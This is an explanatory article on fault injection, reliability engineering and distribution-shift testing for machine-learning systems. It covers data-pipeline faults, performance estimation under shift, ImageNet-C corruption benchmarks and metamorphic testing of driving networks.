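# Fault injection and reliability testing for AI systems under distribution shift

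## What do fault injection, reliability and distribution shift mean for a learned system?

Fault injection means deliberately damaging a computer system in a chosen way and recording how it responds. Engineers developed it for hardware and conventional software, to check that backups take over and that damaged data does not spread. It is one of the tools of reliability engineering, the discipline of estimating how often a system will fail in use and making it fail less often. Both now extend to learned systems, whose behaviour comes at least partly from a model fitted to data. These include image classifiers, language models, and agents, which are programs that let a language model choose and carry out actions with software tools. Learned systems are especially prone to doing well on inputs that resemble their training data but badly on others, even when every part is working. A distribution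 shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a system and the data it receives in use.

Suppose a delivery vehicle carries a camera, and a neural network labels the road signs in each frame. Over a year of driving, the vehicle enters fog, mud dries on the lens, a bit flips in the memory that holds the network's weights (the numbers fitted in training), and an attacker puts a sticker designed to mislead the network on a stop sign. Any of these can cause the vehicle to drive through a junction where it should have stopped. But they are different kinds of event, and a test for one may reveal nothing about the others.

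### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the source of the usual vocabulary. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge to be the cause. In the vehicle, the flipped bit is a fault, the wrong intermediate values the network computes from the damaged weight are errors, and a stop sign reported as a speed limit is a failure.

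The chain from fault to error to failure often stops early. A fault lies dormant until some input or condition activates it, and an error can disappear before anyone outside the system notices, because the system overwrites the bad value, never uses it, or has a redundant copy. The chain can also continue into other components, since one component's failure is a fault for any component that relies on it. The misread sign is a failure of the classifier and a fault for the braking controller. If the controller checks the reading against a map and stops anyway, the vehicle has not failed. Fault, error and failure therefore have definite meanings only once the system's boundary is specified.

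Avižienis and colleagues add two points that are important for learned systems. First, a system can meet its written specification and still fail its users if the specification left something out, and people may then disagree about whether it failed. Second, some failures raise no signal. For example, a classifier's wrong label has the same format as a right one.

### The parts of an injection experiment

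Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer describe the typical setup in *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (1997). The target system runs a workload, which may be real applications, a benchmark or synthetic tasks. An injector introduces faults while a monitor follows the run and collects data for analysis. The experimenter defines a fault model in advance, stating which faults to inject, where, when, for how long and how often. For the vehicle, the workload might be 10,000 recorded frames, and the fault model might be one random bit flipped in one randomly chosen weight, left in place until the software reloads.

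If an injected fault causes no failure, the experimenter still has to find out whether the fault was ever active. Messaline, an injection tool from a laboratory in Toulouse, had a device at each injection point that sensed whether and when the fault produced an error. In experiments with Ferrari, a tool from the University of Texas at Austin, many faults in input/output routines and system libraries went undetected because programs seldom executed those routines. Without a check on activation, a run in which the fault was never active looks the same as one in which the system tolerated it.

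The experiment also needs a fault-free control run. FIST, a tool from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, exposed one processor of a two-processor computer to heavy-ion radiation in a vacuum chamber and used the other as a reference, so that a disagreement between them revealed a flipped bit. The control run matters even more with a learned system, because the model makes mistakes even without an injected fault. If the sign classifier misreads 200 of the 10,000 frames undamaged and 230 with the flipped bit, the net change is 30, but it could consist of 50 new mistakes and 20 accidental corrections, which only a frame-by-frame comparison would reveal. A language model that samples its words at random gives different outputs even on identical runs, so it needs more than one control run.

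The last part is the test oracle, the means of judging whether an output is correct. This is the hardest part to supply for learned systems.

What does such an experiment measure? Hsueh and colleagues are frank that fault injection covers only the faults it emulates, and that it does not yield figures such as the mean time between failures. A little arithmetic shows why. If faults are rare and act separately, the rate of failures in use is roughly

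failure rate ≈ Σ (rate at which fault *f* occurs) × (probability that *f*, once present, leads to failure),

summed over all kinds of fault. Injection estimates the second factor. The first has to come from field records, because in the experiment the engineer decided how often the fault would occur. Any kind of fault missing from the fault model drops out of the sum without a trace.

Fault injection dates back to the 1970s. The first hardware experiments did little more than short connections on circuit boards. In software, Gerald Weinberg proposed in 1970 that programmers should hunt for deliberately planted bugs, an idea he took from an air-defence system that showed radar operators artificial aircraft to keep them alert. Harlan Mills at IBM used planted bugs to estimate how many real ones remained. If testers find 15 of 20 planted bugs along with 30 genuine ones, they have presumably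 found about three quarters of the genuine bugs too, which leaves about ten. This assumes that planted bugs are as hard to find as real ones. In the 1990s the Ballista project at Carnegie Mellon University tested operating systems by calling their standard functions with exceptional values, and crashed some of them completely. Netflix later coined the term chaos engineering and popularized the practice with Chaos Monkey, a tool that shuts down running servers at random. Microsoft's guide *Fault Injection Testing* describes a routine in which engineers measure the system's healthy state, predict what a fault will do, introduce the fault, and compare the result with the healthy baseline. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reviews 160 papers and code repositories.

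### Reliability as a claim about stated conditions

Reliability is the probability that a system delivers correct service for a stated period under stated conditions. If *T* is the time of the first failure and *E* stands for the conditions, then

R(t) = P(T > t | E).

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a reliability claim about an AI system is meaningful only with a failure definition, an operating envelope and evidence. The envelope is the list of conditions under which the claim should hold: the intended users, the inputs, the tools the system relies on, and the expected drift and attacks. Average benchmark accuracy provides none of these, and in their view it measures capability rather than reliability.

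The sign classifier shows how much hangs on the definitions. Suppose it misreads one frame in 10,000, which sounds excellent, and handles ten frames a second. An hour contains 36,000 frames. If mistakes fall independently, the chance of an hour without a single misread frame is 0.9999 raised to the power 36,000, or just under 3 percent. Now define a failure as ten wrong frames in a row, on the grounds that the vehicle can ignore a brief flicker. On the same assumption of independence, such failures practically never happen. But the assumption is a bad one. Consecutive frames look alike, and in a patch of fog the classifier may misread all of them. Whether the vehicle is reliable then depends mostly on whether the envelope includes fog and how much of it there is. (Engineers call the probability distribution of the demands that a system will meet in use its operational profile.)

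Definitions of failure for AI systems must also cover more than wrong outputs. Pan and colleagues count policy violations, unauthorised actions and privacy breaches as failures even when the final answer is right. They count it as correct service when a system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and hands the case to a person. Evidence of reliability combines tests before deployment with monitoring afterwards, and it holds only while conditions stay materially the same.

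### Distribution shift

Write X for an input and Y for its correct answer. A supervised learning problem has a joint distribution, which factors as

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X).

The joint distribution P(X, Y) is the product of P(Y | X), the relation between input and answer, and P(X), how often each input occurs. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students know, sets out the standard division. In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, a vehicle that recognizes road signs starts driving at night, but a stop sign is still a stop sign. In concept drift, P(Y | X) changes and P(X) stays the same, as when a government gives an existing sign a new meaning and the old answer becomes wrong. In label shift, the mix of answers P(Y) changes while P(X | Y), the appearance of each kind of sign, does not, as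 when the vehicle moves to a town with many more stop signs.

Covariate shift harms a model because the model learns P(Y | X) well only where it had plenty of training data. A model that had captured P(Y | X) everywhere would not be harmed.

The division is less clear than the formula suggests. Chen and Xia (2026) point out in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the training distribution determines P(Y | X) only on inputs that it can produce. If dense fog has zero probability in training, P(Y | X) is undefined for foggy images, and a measure of how the relation changed can take any value if it averages over them. Chen and Xia instead pair each training input with nearby inputs from the new distribution and compare the labels across the pairs. A tester who says that only the inputs have changed is therefore often making an assumption that training data alone cannot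 confirm.

Usage varies on whether distribution shift counts as a fault. Yu and colleagues list drift among data faults, next to wrong encodings and mistyped values. Separating shifts from faults is useful in practice because a fault calls for a repair, but after a shift there may be nothing to repair, and the remedy is new training data or a narrower operating envelope.

Testers imitate shifts and faults by perturbing inputs, and what they can conclude depends on how they choose the perturbations. Random perturbations are drawn from a stated distribution, such as noise of a certain strength added to every pixel. If a classifier then misreads 3 percent of the frames, that figure is an estimate of its error rate under that noise. Naturally occurring perturbations, such as blur, rain or a slow network, arise without anyone intending harm, and testers can record or simulate them. They bear on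 reliability in use, provided their mix and severity match those in the field. Adversarial perturbations are found by searching for a change that makes the system fail. A successful search proves that such an input exists, but it doesn't show how often one will turn up, because that depends on whether anyone wants to make one.

### What changes when the program is learned

In conventional software, a programmer writes the decision rules, and a tester can check the program's behavior against the intended rules. In a learned system, training derives the decision logic from data, as *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, describes. Developers train a network to recognize stop signs largely because nobody can write a full specification of what a stop sign looks like.

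This worsens what software engineers call the oracle problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) illustrates it with a function that checks whether a year is a leap year and returns "false" for 1900. To judge that answer, the tester needs an independent authority, here the rule that century years are leap years only when they are divisible by 400. No such rule exists for a photograph of a half-hidden sign, so the authority is usually a person who looked at the picture.

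Partial oracles help somewhat. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general, no oracle is both. For a sign classifier, "the program did not crash" is easy to check and nearly complete, but it is unsound because it accepts any label. When testers cannot check a single output, they can still check relations between outputs, called metamorphic relations. For example, a slightly darker photograph of a stop sign should still be classified as a stop sign. Exact oracles exist in special settings. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) obtains one from a model checker, a program that computes exact properties of a formal model, but this is possible only because the environments it uses are already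 formal models.

More often, as Seca (2021) observes in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, the data itself serves as the oracle, and it may misrepresent the problem. Even a bug-free learning algorithm will then produce a model that behaves wrongly. The checking code can also be faulty. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) notes that every test run uses the oracle without testing it. In one of its examples, an oracle that replays a reference solution against a live database can return the correct value but leave the database in a state that the next reader does not expect.

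A wrong output is harder to interpret in a learned system than in conventional software. One wrong answer from a leap-year function proves that it has a bug. Developers accept a classifier based on aggregate measures such as accuracy, so a single mistake does not necessarily indicate a bug, as *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (2020) notes. Low accuracy may come from a combination of the data, the training code and the underlying software library, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that much of the testing has to move from separate units to the whole system.

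The same holds when a model is one part of a larger service. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and the technician accepts it and takes a wrong action, although no component seems to have failed on its own. An engineer who injected faults into one component at a time could easily miss this failure.

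### Fog, mud, a flipped bit and a sticker

Fog, one of the four events on the delivery vehicle, is a distribution shift. The camera and the network work as built, but P(X) has changed. The sign's correct label stays the same as long as the sign is legible. If the fog is so thick that a person could not read the sign either, the right output is perhaps "unknown", and it is no longer clear that only P(X) has changed. Suitable tests use recorded or simulated images with several densities of fog.

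Whether the mud counts as a fault or a shift depends on the system boundary. It is a physical sensor fault for the vehicle as a whole, but for the classifier, which receives only pixels, it is a change in the inputs, much like fog. Unlike fog, the mud stays in the same place in every frame until someone wipes it off, so a test that uses a new smudge for each image would miss the long runs of consecutive errors that dried mud can produce.

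The flipped bit is clearly a fault and not a distribution shift, because the road looks the same as before. Testing on more photographs will not expose the problem if the memory is sound during the test, so testers have to flip bits deliberately.

Avižienis and colleagues would class the sticker as a malicious external fault, and they add that such a fault usually needs an internal weakness to exploit. The sticker also changes the input, but an adversary chose that change for its effect. A designed sticker might work even if thousands of random ones prove harmless, so finding no failures in random testing is weak evidence that the system can withstand an attack.

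Four separate tests would still leave out the combinations. A flipped bit that barely alters the network's output on a clear photograph, where the network strongly favours one label, could change the predicted label on a foggy one, where two labels are nearly tied. Injecting bit flips only on clear-weather frames therefore doesn't measure tolerance to them in fog.

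## What happens when the data feeding a model is damaged?

Many learned systems take tabular data as input. A model that predicts which customers will cancel a subscription, for example, receives a row of values, called features, such as age, country and hours of listening in the past month. A chain of programs called the data pipeline computes these values from logs and account records. When part of the pipeline breaks, the model usually still receives a row in the right format and returns a prediction, so nothing crashes.

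Damaged data is common. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes seven focus groups with 37 practitioners, mostly from banking and e-commerce. Damaged data was the dominant kind of failure in six of the groups. One team took a few months to notice that a filter was excluding a quarter of its data. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that a dataset at Meta can have tens of thousands of features and that engineering bugs almost always corrupt some of them.

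A single field can go missing. A join, which matches rows in two tables by a shared identifier, can fail and lose every feature from the second table. A feature goes stale when a scheduled update doesn't run. Units and formats can also change, as when a programmer starts recording durations in milliseconds instead of seconds. When values are missing, the harm depends partly on the code that fills them in. *JENGA* (Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann, 2021) describes a software engineer who replaced missing ages with zero, which led a linear model to treat those people as toddlers.

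Retraining can prolong the damage. Shankar and colleagues give the example of an app release in which the audio doesn't work. The audio features go wrong, and the model retrains on them within hours or days. When engineers fix the audio, the model's accuracy drops a second time because it has adapted to the broken values. The usual check before a model is released, a test on held-out recent data, may miss this because the held-out rows contain the same corruption.

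### Injecting faults into labelled data

JENGA, the software library that Schelter and colleagues built, shows the basic procedure. The tester starts with a trained model and a labelled test set, and records the model's score on it. The tester then copies the test set, picks a column and a fraction of the rows, damages those values, and leaves the labels alone. The damaged copy goes through the same gap-filling code and the same model. After several repetitions with freshly drawn rows, the loss is

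loss = V(clean test data) − average of V(damaged copies),

where V is any measure of performance. The old labels remain valid because damage to a record doesn't change the fact behind it. A person whose age field goes blank still earns the same income. The oracle problem, so awkward elsewhere in the testing of learned systems, therefore mostly goes away here.

The fault model needs three settings, which *CURED* (2026), a demonstration tool for errors in tables, lists as type, mechanism and rate. One type of error is a value multiplied by ten because somebody recorded the wrong unit. The mechanism determines which rows contain errors. Errors may occur regardless of the data, depend on another column, or depend on the value itself, as when high earners leave the income field blank. Two experiments with the same 10 percent rate can therefore damage the records of quite different people. The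 software in *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment* (2025) adds duplicates, including altered ones, and outliers of three to five standard deviations.

Schelter and colleagues tested how missing values affect a logistic regression model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They deleted 1, 10, 50 or 99 percent of the values in one of four columns and ran each configuration ten times. They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner. Deletions in the column for class of employer had almost no effect. Deletions in the education column did much more harm, and those in the marital status column did the most. None of the three methods for filling the gaps (a placeholder, the most common value, and a second model's prediction) was best in every case.

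*Machine Learning Data Suitability and Performance Testing Using Fault Injection Testing Framework* (Rahal, Ahmed and Samuelsson, 2023) applies the FIUL-Data framework (Fault Injection for Undesirable Learning in input Data) to models that predict how long a short strand of synthetic DNA takes to pass through a laboratory separation column. One of the framework's two faults removes training records in steps of 10 percent. After each step, the framework retrains the model and scores it on an unchanged test set. On a dataset of 876 compounds, a gradient-boosting model's R² (the share of variance explained) stayed between 0.80 and 0.82 at every step. A support vector model's R² held steady until 60 percent of the training data was gone, then fell to 0.74.

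The other fault removes only compounds that have lost a sulfur atom, and R² tended to rise as more of them were removed, reaching 0.98. But the removal appears to come before the split into training and test data, which would change the test set too, so R² may have risen only because the remaining compounds were easier to predict. Both faults concern how much training data a model needs, not how a model already in use handles a blank field, a wrong unit or a failed join in its inputs.

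### One shift with two possible causes

A fault injection experiment measures the harm a fault does to the people in the test set. Once the model is in use, the population changes too, and the labels needed to measure the harm may arrive weeks later. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service whose model predicts which users won't renew their subscriptions. One week, recorded listening falls. If users are listening less, more of them will leave, and the model may need retraining. But if a join between users and their listening events failed, the pipeline may have filled in zeros for people who listen as much as ever. In that case their risk of leaving is unchanged, and the join needs to be repaired.

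Leest and colleagues separate the true features X from the recorded features X*, which are the only ones available for monitoring. A population change alters P(X, Y), while a pipeline fault alters P(X* | X), the way the pipeline turns true values into recorded ones.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the distinction. Suppose that of 1,000 users, 100 have no activity, and 60 of these leave, while 90 of the 900 active users leave. The model predicts that exactly the inactive users will leave. Its F1 score, which balances missed leavers against false alarms, is

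F1 = 2 × (correctly predicted leavers) / (predicted leavers + actual leavers) = 120 / (100 + 150) = 0.48.

The next batch of 1,000 users shows 550 with zero activity.

- If 450 more users have truly stopped listening, and inactive users still leave at the 60 percent rate, then 330 of the 550 leave, along with 45 of the 450 active users. F1 rises to 660 / (550 + 375) = 0.71.
- If the join failed for a random half of the users, 450 active people now have a recorded activity of zero. Only 60 + 45 = 105 of the 550 leave, and F1 falls to 210 / (550 + 150) = 0.30.

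The recorded inputs are identical in the two cases. Without an assumption about the cause, no method that uses only those inputs and the old labelled data can determine whether the model has become better or worse.

Importance weighting, a standard way to estimate current performance without new labels, rests on one such assumption. The tester takes old labelled examples and gives more weight to the kinds that have become more common:

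V̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) v(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), with w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x).

Here v is the score for one prediction, such as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The weight w is the ratio of the new input density to the old one. For F1, the tester weights the counts in the formula instead. In the streaming example, inactive users get a weight of 0.55/0.10 = 5.5 and active users get 0.45/0.90 = 0.5, which gives an estimate of 0.71. With many features, densities are hard to estimate directly, so testers often train a classifier to tell old rows from new ones and compute the ratio from its probabilities.

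The estimate is sound if P(Y | X*) has stayed the same (the covariate-shift assumption) and the old data contains every kind of input found in the new data. A failed join breaks the first condition. Among users with zero recorded activity, the share who leave drops from 60 percent to 19 percent (105 of 550), because most of them are in fact active. This looks like concept drift, although the users' behaviour has not changed.

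The meaning of missing data can also change in real health records. In *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) found that only 40.5 percent of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 at one healthcare provider had a vaccination tag in their records, although at least 75.7 percent of adults in the region had received a dose. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would rise suddenly, and a missing tag would mean something different. Zhou and colleagues prove that adding a flag for each missing entry restores the covariate-shift assumption, provided that the gaps occur at random or depend only on columns with no gaps.

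The optimal-transport method of Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, starts from the opposite assumption. It pairs new rows with old labelled rows so as to minimize the total cost

Σ c(x_old, x_new) π(x_old, x_new),

where c is usually the squared distance between two rows and π states how much of each old row goes to each new one. Each new row then receives the label of its partner. This suits a camera with a dirty lens, where the picture changes and the correct label doesn't. Decker and colleagues prove that if the shift changes the label probabilities of any row by at most ε, and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the estimated loss is off by at most 2ε. The bound applies to the true transformation, and a pairing inferred from samples can add errors of its own. They also point out that estimation without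 labels is provably impossible if the shift can be of any kind.

In the streaming example, optimal transport would match 450 of the newly inactive users with previously active ones and assign them the active users' 10 percent rate of leaving. Its estimate would be 0.30 whether the join had failed or people had stopped listening. Importance weighting would give 0.71 in both cases.

Leest and colleagues ran the comparison on real churn data with a classifier built from decision trees. They simulated behaviour change by over-sampling low-activity users, and a join failure by setting the activity features to zero in a random half of the rows. The table gives the average absolute error of each estimate of the F1 score over 30 draws. The "no change" column gives the error from assuming the old score still holds.

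| What changed | No change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| User behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Join failure | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works when its assumption holds, and otherwise does worse than using no method. The 0.01 is slightly optimistic, because over-sampling people by their activity necessarily preserves the relation between activity and churn. When both changes occur, assuming no change gives the best result, probably because the two changes push the F1 score in opposite directions, as in the invented example. An engineer couldn't count on them offsetting each other by chance.

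### Reproducing the changes on labelled data

Leest and colleagues propose identifying which changes occurred, reproducing each of them on old labelled data, and running the model on the result. For example, if age is missing in 60 percent of new rows, the tester blanks ages in the labelled data until 60 percent are missing, then fills the gaps with the production code. The tester then reweights the labelled rows to match the new population, computing the weights only from features that the fault didn't affect, such as country and activity. The model's weighted score on these altered rows is the estimate of its current performance.

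To estimate what a repair would gain, the tester runs a second test with one fault removed and everything else as before:

gain = V(current population, all faults except *j*) − V(current population, all faults).

The method depends on the pipeline keeping records that reveal how it produced each value. Leest and colleagues work this out for six faults.

| Fault | What the pipeline must record | How to reproduce it on labelled data |
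|---|---|---|
| Missing field | A flag set before the gap is filled | Blank the field at the new rate, then fill it as in production |
| Failed join | Whether the join found a match for each row | Blank all features from the joined table together |
| Stale snapshot | The age of the stored values | Substitute values from a snapshot of that age |
| Lagging event stream | The delay between events and features | Cut off the latest events and recompute |
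| Changed mapping | The raw source value beside the feature | Map old source values as the new data does |
| Partial software update | The version that processed each row | Assign versions in the new proportions and recompute the features |

In the invented streaming example, a join flag would show the tester which estimate to use. If half the rows carried a failure flag and activity in the remaining rows looked the same as before, the tester would zero half of the labelled rows and get 0.30. If no row carried the flag, the tester would reweight instead and get 0.71.

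The weights correct only for population changes that show up in the unaffected features. If the activity data is stale and people of the same age and country start listening less, reweighting by age and country will not reveal the drop.

For the main experiments, Leest and colleagues injected the six faults into real datasets whose populations already differed between the old and new data. They tested three families of model on the twelve public tasks of the TableShift benchmark and on predicting churn, taxi trip durations and loan defaults. In one setting the activity snapshot was 7 or 14 days old, and in another the taxi data lagged by up to 10 or 20 minutes.

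The combined estimate was usually the most accurate. With missing values in the churn data, its average error in F1 was 6.8 points on a scale of 100, against 11.2 for assuming no change, 9.9 for importance weighting and 15.7 for optimal transport. Reproducing only the population change left an error of 9.5 points, and reproducing only the fault left 10.2. For taxi trips with changed mappings or scales, importance weighting's estimate of R² was off by 0.70, no better than assuming no change, while the combined estimate was off by 0.05. One exception was the loan data with missing values, where assuming no change gave the smallest error in F1.

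When the test also reproduced the population change, estimates of the gain from a repair were more accurate for every reported combination of dataset, fault and metric. For missing values in the churn data, the average error in the estimated F1 gain fell from 2.4 points to 1.6.

These results come from favourable conditions. The experimenters injected the faults themselves, so they knew which ones were present and had the records needed to reproduce them. In a further test, they injected four simultaneous faults and treated only some as identified. The error grew as more faults went unidentified, but the combined estimate of current performance still beat importance weighting on every dataset and metric when at least one fault was identified. The experimenters did not test the effect of engineers identifying the wrong fault, and they haven't yet tried the method on real incidents. The pipelines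 were also shallow compared with those in large companies, where a feature may depend on many layers of other features.

A simulated twelve-week deployment of the churn model, with labels arriving after 37 days, gives some idea of how the method works in practice. In week 9, correcting a change in monetary units offered the largest available gain. The combined test identified this repair but underestimated its benefit, while a test on the old population suggested that the repair would do slight harm. In week 8, the method missed a sharp fall in performance that coincided with a near doubling of the churn rate. The fall was in the data before anyone injected a fault, and its cause is unknown.

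### Why the size of a drift says little about harm

In week 6 of the same deployment, the join to the user-profile table failed for a substantial share of users, but fixing it would have helped little. A changed payment mapping mattered more. An engineer who ranked alerts by the number of affected rows could have started with the wrong repair.

Meta tried alerting its engineers when the share of non-missing values in a feature dropped by more than 30 percent. According to Shankar and colleagues, this produced so many false alarms that engineers silenced the alerts and eventually abandoned the method. A large drop may do little harm if the model barely uses the feature or if other features carry the same information, as the nearly harmless deletions in the JENGA experiment suggest.

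Data can also change in ways that seriously harm a model while a summary dashboard shows little or no drift. Zhou and colleagues construct a case with two columns that are copies of the same quantity. In the old data, the first column is almost always blank and the second is almost complete. In the new data, the reverse is true. Half of all entries are blank in both periods, so overall completeness doesn't change. But a linear model fitted to the old data relies on the second column, so on the new data it does no better than guessing the average.

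Better alerts combine several signals. One team in the focus groups of Leest and colleagues acts only when a feature's missing rate and the distribution of predictions shift together. Meta's later system groups correlated features and compares each day with several earlier days, so that an ordinary weekend doesn't trigger an alert. On Instagram data, the share of its alerts that pointed to real problems averaged 2.1 times the baseline's. Such alerts waste less of engineers' time, but they still can't replace an estimate of performance. In the invented streaming example, predicted leavers jump from 100 to 550 both when F1 rises to 0.71 and when it falls to 0.30.

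## How is a model tested on inputs unlike its training data?

A tester can imitate a failed join by blanking some columns of a table. Fog and varied wording are harder to imitate, because fog changes nearly every pixel of a photograph and customers can word the same request in countless ways. Testers of image and language models therefore use three methods. They can apply computed changes, such as artificial fog, to labelled examples. They can check whether a model's outputs before and after a change are related as they should be. They can also collect new examples from another place, time or source. Computed changes take by far the least work, so it is important to know whether a model that withstands them will also withstand real changes.

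### Corruption suites

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a widely used test set, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They wrote 15 programs that each degrade a picture in one way, and applied them to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as heavy compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of every photograph. Where possible, the programs vary the corruption between pictures, so that the fog, for example, is different in each one. Every corrupted version keeps the label of the original photograph.

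Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, usually hides an object more than a change of brightness does. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's error rates by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For network *f* and corruption *c*, the corruption error is

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c),

where E(f, s, c) is the share of images that *f* misclassifies at severity *s*, and the sums run over the five severities. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. A second measure, the relative corruption error, subtracts each network's error on clean images first:

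relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean)].

The two measures can differ widely. On clean images, AlexNet has an error rate of 43.5 percent, and ResNet-50, a later standard network, has one of 23.9 percent. Suppose that fog raises these to 80 and 60 percent on average. ResNet-50's corruption error is then 60/80, or 75 percent, which looks like solid progress. But its relative corruption error is 36.1/36.5, or 99 percent, because fog raises its error rate by almost as many points as it raises AlexNet's.

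The real results looked much like this.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE (%) | Relative mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that better scores on corrupted images mostly reflected higher overall accuracy. Some later designs improved on both measures. DenseNet-121 makes slightly more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images but loses less accuracy when the images are corrupted.

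A network's mCE does not estimate how often it will fail in use. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy over corruptions at roughly their real-world frequencies, but their benchmark gives frost, fog and pixelation equal weight. The mCE also divides the network's errors by AlexNet's, so it can't be read as an ordinary error rate. To estimate failures in use, an engineer would have to weight the raw error rates by how often each corruption occurs, as with other injected faults.

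The same work also tests much smaller changes. It turns each photograph into a short sequence of frames in which, for example, the picture grows slightly at each step. The score is the share of steps at which the predicted class changes. For ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, the predicted class changed at 15.6 percent of the steps in the scaling sequences.

### Metamorphic tests

Counting changes between neighbouring frames requires no labels, only the expectation that the right answer stays the same. This is a simple metamorphic relation. *DeepRoad* (2018), which describes a testing method for self-driving software, gives the general form

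p(g(x)) = h(p(x)) for every input x,

where p is the program, g changes the input, and h gives the corresponding change in the output. For the sine function, sin(−x) = −sin(x), so a tester can compare two outputs of a sine program without knowing the correct value of either.

If a network takes a photograph of the road and outputs a steering angle, mirroring the photograph should reverse the sign of the angle. A network that steers 4 degrees right on the original and 1 degree left on the mirror image has made at least one mistake, although the test doesn't show which answer is wrong. The relation may not hold on a two-way road, because the mirror image shows the car on the wrong side and a careful driver would probably steer differently.

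*DeepTest* (2017) describes a tool that applied such relations to three steering networks from a public competition. It changed photographs by blurring, rotating, shifting or brightening them, or by adding artificial rain or fog, and it searched for combinations of changes that activated more of a network's neurons. The strictest relation would require exactly the same steering angle before and after the change. That would produce many false alarms, since several slightly different angles are safe on any stretch of road. The tool's developers instead accepted an output if

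(human driver's angle − network's angle on the changed image)² ≤ λ × MSE,

where MSE is the network's mean squared error on unchanged images and the tester chooses λ.

This rule uses the human driver's angle, so it works only on photographs that already have a label, and it gives up one of the main attractions of metamorphic testing, the ability to test without labels. The tolerance also grows with the network's ordinary error, which makes the test easier for less accurate networks. One network had an MSE of 0.06, on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees. With λ = 5, the rule accepts squared errors up to 0.30, or deviations of nearly 14 degrees. With the same λ, a network with an MSE of 0.10 could be off by almost 18 degrees.

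The number of errors the tool reports depends largely on λ. For the simple transformations, with the same networks and other settings, *DeepTest* reports 23,391 violations at λ = 1, but only 330 at λ = 5 and 3 at λ = 10. Adding rain, fog and combined changes brings the total at λ = 5 to 6,339. The developers looked through these and judged 130 to be false alarms. However, 4,112 of the violations came from a single network in artificial fog, and these may well all reflect the same weakness.

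When the tool rotates a photograph by a large angle, such as 30 degrees, someone has to look at the image to determine the correct steering angle. To exclude such cases, the developers kept a simple transformation only if the network's average error on the changed images stayed close to its error on the originals. This filter removes invalid relations, but it would also remove a valid one if the network failed it on most images, which is the failure a tester would most like to find. The developers did not apply the filter to rain, fog or combined transformations.

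A model can also satisfy a metamorphic relation and still be useless. A network that always steers straight ahead gives the same angle in sunshine, rain and fog. Testers therefore need ordinary accuracy tests as well as metamorphic ones.

Similar checks work on text. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "contrastive evaluations" for tests that compare a model's outputs on matched versions of one input. If a model sorts complaints by topic, changing the customer's name should not change the topic it assigns, but changing "my parcel arrived broken" to "my parcel never arrived" should. The second comparison catches a model that gives every complaint the same label.

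*A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems*, which reviews 141 studies published up to the end of 2020, found that testing was the most popular research topic, but that engineers had only prototypes and proposals with weak experimental support.

### Collected shifts

Researchers collect new data to test how models handle changes that nobody programmed. ImageNetV2 is a second test set for ImageNet that repeats the original collection procedure as closely as possible. Networks do worse on it than on the original, although people do about equally well on both (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*). ObjectNet is a crowdsourced set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings.

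The WILDS benchmark draws its shifts from practical uses of machine learning. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) studied three of its datasets. In the first, a model classifies satellite images. It is trained on images from 2002 to 2013, tested on images from 2016 to 2018, and scored by its accuracy in the region where it does worst. In the second, a model identifies animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and the test photographs come from cameras not used in training. In the third, a model detects tumours in images of tissue, and the test images come from a hospital not in the training data, with its own staining and imaging procedures.

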